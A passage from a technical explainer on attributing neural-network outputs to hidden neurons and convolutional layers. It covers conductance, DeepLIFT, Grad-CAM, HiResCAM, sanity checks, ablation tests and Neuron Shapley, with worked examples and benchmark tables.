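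Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases where positive and negative inputs to a neuron hide each other's effects. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Rescale rule gives all the credit to x₁, as integrated gradients does. RevealCancel separates the positive and negative parts of the neuron's input and averages the effect of adding each part before and after the other. This gives x₁ and x₂ 0.5 each, matching the Shapley value.

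### A straight path inside the layer

Integrated gradients can also follow a straight line in the layer itself, from its activations for the baseline, y′, to its activations for the input, y. With g as the part of the network above the layer, the score is

$$\mathrm{LayerIG}_j=(y_j-y_j')\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\bigl(y'+\beta(y-y')\bigr)\,d\beta$$

Conductance instead moves the input in a straight line, and the lower layers determine how the activations change. In the two-neuron example, the activations also move in a straight line, from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the scores are again 2 and −1. The same is true of any ReLU network with a zero baseline if its layers add no constants, because doubling the input doubles every activation. Most networks have constants, so their neurons switch on and off at different points and the activations' path bends.

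A second small network shows how much this can matter. Its single input x goes from 0 to 2, and it computes

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2x-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\bigr),\qquad y_2=x,\qquad F=y_1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-1)$$

The first neuron rises to 2 by x = 1 and then falls back to 1. The second neuron acts as a gate that opens only after x = 1. The output goes from 0 to 1.

| Method | y₁ | y₂ | Sum |
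|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Straight path in the layer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average gradient along the input's path, times total change | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Conductance gives y₁ a negative score because the gate is shut while y₁ rises and open while y₁ falls. That score is accurate for the path, but most people would want a positive one, because y₁ never lowers the output when the gate is held fixed, it ends up more active than at the baseline, and the output would be 0 without it.

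The straight path gives it a positive score, but passes through combinations of activations that no input can produce, such as y₁ = 0.5 with y₂ = 1. Conductance uses only activations that the lower layers produce for some blend of baseline and input, though these blends can look unnatural.

The last row shows a method that Arora and colleagues found in recent work on language models. It multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change, so it doesn't account for the neuron changing faster at some points on the path than at others. They consider it a reasonable approximation if the rate of change is roughly constant. In the example, it violates completeness. Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled" way of applying integrated gradients to internal neurons, but note that recent benchmarks instead use this approximation or a straight path in the activations.

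### Do natural axioms single out conductance?

In the 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues justify conductance with axioms, meaning properties that any sensible score should have. They begin with three:

- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two functions of the layer, a neuron's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the two functions.
- Insensitivity: a neuron whose value never affects the output scores zero.
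- Completeness: the scores in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Any method with these properties is provably a path method or a weighted average of several. A path method follows a path through the layer's activations from their baseline values to their actual ones, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step, and sums the results. The proof covers activations on a finite grid. Linearity and insensitivity reduce the method to a set of weights on the steps between neighbouring grid points. Completeness forces these weights to behave like a fluid that flows from the baseline to the actual activations without leaking, and such a flow can always be split into paths.

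Activation satisfies none of the three axioms. Gradient times activation and internal influence satisfy the first two but not completeness. Conductance and the straight path are both path methods, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that completeness holds for every path with the right end points, so choosing a path requires further assumptions.

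Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add a fourth axiom, partition consistency. If the neurons and inputs can be split into matching groups, so that each group of neurons depends only on its own group of inputs, each group of neurons should receive the same total score as its inputs. Suppose y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂ and F = √y₁ · y₂, which equals x₁ · x₂. At the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives each input ½, and conductance gives each neuron ½. A straight path through the neurons' values gives 1/3 to y₁ and 2/3 to y₂. (The paper prints 2/3 for y₁, but the argument only requires a score other than ½.) They prove that no method using a single fixed path that ignores the layers below can meet the fourth axiom, and that conductance meets all four. They don't prove that conductance is the only method that does, which they say would require another axiom.

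There are also doubts about the theorem's scope. Dhamdhere and colleagues leave out the proof for continuous activations, which they consider mathematically heavy and of little practical relevance. Lundstrom and colleagues examined the corresponding claim about network inputs, which Sundararajan and colleagues had taken from research on dividing costs among customers. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and no customer's share is negative. Neural networks have no such restrictions, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false for them if no feature may reverse direction along a path. They say it is an open question whether the claim holds when features may reverse direction.

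They restore the original claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values to their actual ones. Conductance violates this axiom for hidden neurons. In the gate example, raising either neuron never lowers the output, yet y₁ scores −0.5. The straight path in the layer satisfies non-decreasing positivity but violates partition consistency. Both axioms seem reasonable, so choosing between the two methods means deciding which axiom to give up.

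Another test is whether a neuron keeps its score when other neurons in the layer are replaced without changing the function. Take F = y₁ · y₂ with y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, again at (1, 1). Now replace the second neuron with two identical ones, each equal to √x₂, and multiply all three. The function and the first neuron are unchanged. Conductance still gives the first neuron ½, and the two new neurons get ¼ each. The straight path lowers the first neuron's score from ½ to 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same complaint about DeepLIFT, reasoning that it must treat interchangeable neurons alike. They also say that DeepLIFT satisfies all four axioms, but the product example of Ancona and colleagues is a counterexample for completeness.

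Leino and colleagues derived their averaged gradient from different axioms. One, slice invariance, requires a neuron's score to stay the same when the rest of its layer changes in this way, and conductance satisfies it. Another requires an input's score in a linear model to equal its coefficient. This conflicts with completeness, under which the score is the coefficient times the change in the input. They doubt that completeness is necessary even for scores that divide up an amount. They point to two measures of voting power in game theory, only one of which is complete, and to a proof that the right choice between them depends on how independently the voters act. Still, it is hard to give up completeness if the aim is to divide the output among the neurons.

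### A comparison on real networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score makes a practical difference, using GoogLeNet and four sets of five ImageNet classes (one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random sets). For each scoring method, they averaged the filters' scores over about 30 pictures per class and selected the filters with the highest averages. They then trained a linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on about 20 other pictures per class. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, in percent.

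| Score used to select filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance has the highest accuracy in every column, and its lead over gradient times activation shrinks from 12 points to about 3. In a similar test on a network that sorts questions by type of answer, accuracy with five filters ranged from 54% for activation to 87% for conductance, while with 20 all four methods reached 91% to 94%. The choice of score therefore matters most when few filters are used.

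The test measures how well the selected filters tell classes apart, which is related to how much they contribute but not the same. A filter can be a good sign of a class even if the network hardly uses it. The comparison also omits conductance's closest alternatives, DeepLIFT and the straight path. In tests that remove neurons one at a time, gradient times activation does better than conductance.

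### Choosing the baseline

The baseline matters for hidden neurons as much as it does for pixels. If we change the baseline in the first example from (0, 0) to (1, 1), y₁ starts at 2 and rises to 3, a range in which the output no longer responds to it. The conductances change from 2 and −1 to 0 and −1, so the neuron that contributed most now contributes nothing.

Comparing an input with a baseline can hide neurons that matter. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird with a black image as the baseline. The bird's black pixels are the same in both images, so their scores are zero. Similarly, a hidden neuron that responds to darkness would be active for both images, so its conductance could be close to zero even if the network relied on it.

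Gradient times activation always uses zero activation as its baseline, whereas conductance and DeepLIFT use the neuron's activation for a baseline input that the user chooses. These baselines can differ even when that input is all zeros, because the network's bias terms can still make the neuron active.

To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use an all-zero image because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. Others average the scores over a black and a white image, or over pictures from the training data. Scores averaged over several baselines sum to the output for the input minus the average output for the baselines.

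### Running cost and software

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje timed the methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Neuron Integrated Gradients took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, and multiplying the gradient by the change in activation took about 14. Using ten times as many steps only about doubled the running time, so much of that time was overhead. Their program handled one picture at a time, and they expected better batching to speed it up. Batching would narrow the gap with DeepLIFT but not close it, because Neuron Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, while DeepLIFT needs a single backward pass.

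Captum's *Layer Attribution* and Captum's *Neuron Attribution* document ready-made versions of all these scores for PyTorch.

| Score | Captum class | Backward passes per input | Sums to the change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | LayerActivation | None | No |
| Gradient times activation | LayerGradientXActivation | 1 | Not in general |
| Internal influence | InternalInfluence | 1 per step | No |
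| Total conductance | LayerConductance | 1 per step | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | LayerDeepLift | 1 | Yes, unless the network multiplies activations |
| Straight path in the layer | LayerIntegratedGradients | 1 per step | Yes |

A separate class, NeuronConductance, breaks the score down by input feature for one neuron at a time. LayerConductance follows the procedure of Shrikumar and colleagues. NeuronIntegratedGradients does not, despite its name. It is a neuron attribution method, so it doesn't involve the output.

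The methods that use a path take 50 steps by default. The default baseline in Captum is all zeros, which for the small classifier means mid-grey instead of black. LayerConductance, LayerDeepLift and LayerIntegratedGradients can also return a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. LayerDeepLift supports only the Rescale rule and a limited set of nonlinear functions. Captum's documentation recommends it for large datasets because it is fast.

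For a last hidden layer that feeds directly into the logits, gradient times activation is enough if zero activation is a sensible baseline. In earlier layers, conductance is a good default for a few inputs, and DeepLIFT is a good default for many if the two methods agree on a small sample. If a neuron's conductance has a surprising sign, plotting its activation along the path will show whether it rose and then fell, as in the gate example.

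## Heatmaps drawn from a convolutional layer

Each neuron in a convolutional layer corresponds to a position in the picture, so the neurons' contribution scores can also show where the evidence for a class is. Adding up the scores of all channels at each position gives a coarse heatmap. The two best-known methods for drawing these heatmaps are class activation mapping, from 2015, and Grad-CAM, from 2016.

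### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network replaces each channel with its average over all positions (global average pooling), and each logit is a weighted sum of these averages. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and w_k the channel's weight for class c. Leaving out the constant, the logit is

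$$z_c=\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Both expressions add up the same products in different orders. The bracket on the right is the heatmap, which has one number per position. The average of those numbers is the logit, so the heatmap accounts for the whole logit.

The drawback is that many networks end differently. VGG16, for example, has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so a user would have to rebuild and retrain it. The rebuilt version misclassified 33.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 30.4% for the original.

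### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reported those error rates and proposed a method that leaves the network as it is. Grad-CAM replaces the weight w_k with an average gradient:

1. Run the picture through the network and record the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every neuron in that layer.
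3. Average each channel's gradients over all positions, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each channel's activations by its weight and add up the channels at each position.
5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

As a formula, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

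In a network with the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient is w_k/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM also takes little compute, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes, and they found the maps located objects less well without this step. Most programs then rescale the map so its highest value is 1. The colours therefore show only relative strength, and a class with hardly any support can get a map as bright as the predicted class's.

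Enlarging the map makes it look more precise than it is. VGG16's last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, and the small classifier's has a 5 by 5 grid after pooling. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, names poor resolution as a general weakness of these maps. Each cell also depends on more of the picture than the map suggests. In the small classifier, a cell depends on a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture, but the enlarged map shows it as a spot about 6 pixels wide.

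### Averaging can hide a negative effect

Step 3 gives each channel a single weight, even if the channel raises the class score at one position and lowers it at another. A channel's effect can vary this way when the layers above treat positions differently, as a fully connected layer does. The table shows a layer with two channels and a 2 by 2 grid of positions. The last two columns give the heatmap values before negative totals become zero.

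| Position | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Grad-CAM | Position by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

Channel 1 has an average gradient of 0.5. So does channel 2, because (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top left and bottom right corners the same value, 0.5 × 4 = 2. But channel 2 is active only at the bottom right, where its gradient is −1. If this layer feeds directly into the logit, that corner contributes −1 × 4 = −4 to the logit, so the heatmap shows evidence against the class as evidence for it.

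Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels:

$$H_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This is gradient times activation, with a separate value for each position. The values, in the table's last column, sum to −2, which is the logit without its constant term. Setting the negative value to zero leaves only the top left corner on the map.

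Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the positions that raise the class's logit. The proof covers only the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. Whether the choice of method matters therefore depends on what follows the last convolutional layer.

| After the last convolutional layer | Examples | Which map is exact there |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which are identical |
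| One fully connected layer | Versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that Draelos and Carin built for their tests | HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG16, the small classifier | None of them |

"Exact" here refers to cells of the layer's grid, and each cell still draws on a wide patch of the picture.

In Draelos and Carin's networks, Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's exact ones for all 20 object classes tested. They showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines. The less accurate maps therefore looked better, which is a reason not to choose a method by how well its maps fit the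 object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, for example, a correct map should mark the tracks.

The difference could matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These selected examples don't show how often such errors occur.

### Scrambling the weights

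A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this problem. The model-randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the logits down, and compares the maps before and after. The data-randomisation test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in either test cannot help anyone find errors in the network.

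Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes pixel gradients but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a neural network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail, also failed.

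In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still recognisable after several stages of scrambling, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the scores became random almost immediately, a change that a viewer who saw only the strength of the scores would have missed. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure. On structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, its maps changed about as little as those of the methods that failed.

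Later researchers have disputed what the test can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation then passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label. It probably failed earlier because, when a picture contains only one object, it outlines that object whether the network is trained or random.

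Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) object to using the test to rank methods. They prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, since a noisy map never resembles the one before it. They also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same while the lower layers are intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect anything computed above them, whether or not the higher layers are randomized. They also report that Guided Backpropagation predicted how the output changes when parts of the picture are blurred better than plain gradients and integrated gradients did.

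These objections give the test a smaller role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other tests. Grad-CAM has continued to pass. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 pictures and measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization, where 1 would mean that the positions kept their order. The correlation fell to 0.39 when the final classifier was randomized and to between 0.15 and 0.18 when most of the network was.

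### Whether a heatmap reveals errors

Hospitals might hope to use heatmaps to catch mistakes, on the theory that a prediction is probably wrong if its heatmap highlights the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They used a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), each of which made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Both models' Grad-CAM maps passed the model-randomisation test.

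On X-rays that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of the map fell inside the finding in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM is exact for its last layer. The misses don't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong, because the network may have relied on something outside the finding.

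To look for errors, the researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For DenseNet-121, a correct positive result had a more concentrated map than a wrong one 48% of the time at the original hospital and 62% of the time in Hanoi. Chance would give 50%. The network's confidence did better on the same comparison, with 65% and 69%. Adding the heatmap measure to a detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse, because more concentrated maps had been associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but were associated with fewer in Hanoi.

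Chapagai and colleagues point out that, in a network with global average pooling, the map is only a rearrangement of the class score. It therefore isn't independent evidence about whether the score is right. Although the study covers one kind of image and one way of summarising a map, it is large and gives hospitals little reason to rely on heatmaps as a warning system.

### Heatmaps for transformers

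Vision transformers have no convolutional channels. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into 196 patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each. It computes the logits from an additional class token, which collects information from the patches. A user can apply Grad-CAM by arranging the patch tokens in a grid and treating each entry of the tokens as a channel, but has to choose which of the network's many intermediate results to use.

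Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible maps for one ViT-B/16 model and one picture. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the final layer can be nearly blank because the patch tokens there no longer affect the logits. Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers, 26 justified their adaptation or cited one, and 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks. Readers often can't tell which map a paper shows, or whether its researchers picked the most convincing one.

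Grad-CAM's results also depend on the type of transformer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows its Grad-CAM results for four of the networks.

| Network | Brightest point inside a box around the object | Share of the heat on the object itself |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
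| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The first measure is lenient, since the boxes are large and usually central. By the second, even the good maps had over 40% of their heat outside the boxes. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than chance at placing the brightest point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's linear attention, which combines information from all positions with less computation than standard attention, but leaves each cell representing the whole picture instead of the pixels beneath it. The networks also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show that linear attention is the cause. Rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method's success on convolutional networks is weak evidence that it will work on a transformer.

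Newer methods for transformers also try to keep the negative evidence that Grad-CAM discards. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) maps both positive and negative evidence, and tests the maps by removing patches from most to least important, then in reverse. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means that the map ranks the patches better. On ImageNet the gap was 0.38, only slightly larger than the closest competitor's 0.37.

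*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that Grad-CAM may highlight background or imaging artefacts and that users must choose the layer carefully. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) recommends that every paper state the layer, the output the heatmap explains, and any rescaling or threshold.

### Which property of the region mattered

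Like a map of pixel scores, even an exact heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map can locate a cat in a photograph without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They proposed Guided Grad-CAM to help explain such choices, and its maps highlighted the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. But Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights, so the stripes might appear on the map simply because they are in the photograph.

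Adding up the channels hides how much each one contributed to the heatmap. Suppose three channels respond to stripes, pointed ears and orange fur. In one network they contribute 3, 1 and 0 at the cat's head, and in another they contribute 0, 0 and 4. Both heatmaps show a 4 there, although the first network relied mostly on stripes and the second only on colour. To tell the two apart, a user has to keep the channels' separate scores and find out what each channel responds to.

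## Checking contribution scores by removing neurons

The usual way to check contribution scores is ablation, which means switching a neuron off, measuring how much the output changes, and comparing the change with the neuron's score. If r_j is the value that replaces the activation of neuron j, the neuron's ablation score is

$$A_j=F(y)-F(y\ \text{with}\ y_j=r_j)$$

A positive score means that removing the neuron lowered the output, so the neuron had supported that output. In the earlier network F = min(y₁, 2) − y₂, the activations are 3 and 1 and the output is 1. Setting y₁ to zero lowers the output to −1, and setting y₂ to zero raises it to 2. The ablation scores are 2 and −1, the same as the conductances. Gradient times activation fails the check here because it gives y₁ a score of 0.

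### Removing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran this check on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and ablated them one at a time by setting the filter's bias to minus infinity, which makes its activation zero at every position. They recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit each time, then did the same with the top ten filters according to each of the other scores. They also compared scores with ablations for the 256 filters of their sentiment network, using 100 sentences. The table shows the correlation between each score and the ablation scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

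| Score | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A filter's activation barely predicts the effect of removing it. Internal influence is a worse predictor on the sentiment network, where filters with higher scores tended to have lower ablation scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to internal influence leaving out the scale of the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. Conductance multiplies by these numbers, which are mostly negative in this network. Without that factor, internal influence gets many signs wrong.

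They also counted how many filters they had to ablate before GoogLeNet changed its prediction. When they chose filters by conductance, it took an average of 3.7 out of 5,484. Only three pictures needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Ablating the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for just 5 of the 100 pictures. They don't give this count for gradient times activation, the closest competitor to conductance in the table.

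Each GoogLeNet correlation covers a different set of filters, the ten that the method ranked highest. This is a weakness, because a method could do well by selecting filters whose effects are easy to predict.

Conductance did best on average in the same researchers' feature-selection test, which removes nothing from the network, but the results varied widely between sets of classes. Five filters chosen by conductance gave 88% accuracy on a set of unrelated classes but 49% on types of water vessel. With 15 filters, internal influence reached 72% on the vessels and conductance 71%, a difference of about one test picture.

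### Does the test favour gradient times activation?

Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the high correlations of gradient times activation an artefact of ablating filters one at a time. The mathematics supports them up to a point. For a small change in one neuron, the output changes by the gradient times the size of the change, so

$$A_j\approx(y_j-r_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}$$

If the replacement value r_j is zero, the right-hand side is gradient times activation. Researchers who study language models call this kind of approximation attribution patching. The approximation is exact if the output is linear in the neuron. The sentiment network is probably close to linear in its pooled filters, because only a ten-neuron layer separates them from the logit. Replacing activations with zero also suits gradient times activation because zero is its built-in baseline.

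Two tiny networks show what ablating neurons one at a time can miss. In both, y₁ = y₂ = 1, each neuron copies its input, the output is 1, and the baseline is zero.

| | F = min(y₁ + y₂, 1) | F = y₁ · y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation, each | 0 | 1 |
| Conductance, each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

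In the left-hand network, either neuron can produce the full output alone, so removing one changes nothing. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the right-hand network, the output requires both neurons, so removing either one destroys it, and the two ablation scores add up to twice the output. Gradient times activation matches the single ablations exactly in both networks, so it gives the same misleading scores. Conductance and the Shapley value divide the output correctly between the neurons, but neither predicts the effect of removing one.

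So whether the agreement is an artefact depends on what the scores are for. Someone planning to delete one filter from an otherwise intact network needs the ablation score, which gradient times activation estimates with little computation. Explaining how the layer as a whole produced the output requires considering groups of filters.

When Shrikumar and colleagues removed neurons in groups, the gradient no longer had an advantage. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those for an all-black image and reset them all to those reference values at once. They compared the change in the top class's logit, relative to the average logit, with the sum of the neurons' scores. The table gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

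| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients (total conductance), 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient times change from the reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The first three methods are nearly tied. That fits the criticism by Dhamdhere and colleagues, but it doesn't favor conductance, which should have had an advantage when neurons were removed together. Using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't help, so numerical error isn't the explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same tie elsewhere, because multiplying a single gradient by the change fails when the output has levelled off.

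In the second layer, DeepLIFT with its default rules had a 43% lower error than the Rescale version. In fully connected layers, the default rules apply RevealCancel, which is meant for positive and negative inputs that hide each other's effects. The result comes from one small network, but it suggests that accounting for interactions matters more than choosing between a gradient method and a path method.

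### Redundancy in trained networks

A network's redundancy depends partly on how it was trained. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons and removed the 40 that contributed most. Accuracy fell to chance in the network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in the one trained without it, because its computation was distributed over more neurons. A small drop in accuracy after removing neurons can therefore mean either that their contribution scores were wrong or that the remaining neurons compensated for the loss.

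In very large networks, the effect of a single neuron can be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much worse it predicted the text of its own reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the effect of a dummy change no bigger than a rounding error. When Mishra scored neurons on two separate halves of the data, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

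The effects of removing neurons one at a time didn't add up to the effect of removing them together. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the single effects was negative, but removing the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel. However, if each effect is smaller than the measurement error, the sum could largely be accumulated error, and a slight bias in rounding might explain why all 50 sums had the same sign. Either way, single-neuron ablations are unsuitable for checking scores in such a model.

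### Keeping neurons instead of removing them

Leino and colleagues reversed the test by keeping a few neurons in a layer of VGG16 and removing the rest. For each class, they kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence. One reduced network recognised far more chainsaws than the full network. They call a reduced network an expert for a class if it recognises more of the class's pictures than the full network does, without losing precision. The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer's neurons.

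Removing neurons tests whether they are necessary, while keeping only those neurons tests whether they are sufficient. In the redundant network above, each neuron is sufficient but not necessary, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. An expert's higher recall probably comes partly from removing neurons that favour rival classes. The higher recall shows that the selected neurons carry information about the class, but not that the full network used that information well.

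### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by averaging a neuron's effect over every possible combination of other neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to a network's filters. Let N be the set of all n filters and V(S) the network's accuracy when only the filters in S work normally. The value of filter j is

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

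Each term is the accuracy gained by adding filter j to the set S, and the binomial coefficient gives every set size the same total weight. This is the only way to divide a network's performance among its filters that gives a score of zero to filters that never affect performance, gives interchangeable filters equal scores, and makes each filter's score for the sum of two performance measures equal the sum of its scores for each. V can be any performance measure, such as recall for one class or accuracy on one group of people.

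The number of sets doubles with every filter, so nobody can evaluate the formula directly for a real network. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by sampling:

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time in that order and record the drop in accuracy each time. To remove a filter, replace its output with its mean over a set of pictures.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and count the remaining filters as contributing nothing in this round.
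4. Repeat with new orders and average each filter's drops. Keep sampling only the filters that might or might not belong in the top 100.

In the redundant network there are two orders. Whichever neuron goes first costs nothing and whichever goes second costs 1, so each averages 0.5.

Neuron Shapley was tested on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Removing the top 30 reduced the network to guessing, which took about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance. For the class "carousel", accuracy was 8% after removing the top 20 filters ranked by Neuron Shapley and 40% after removing the top 20 ranked by conductance.

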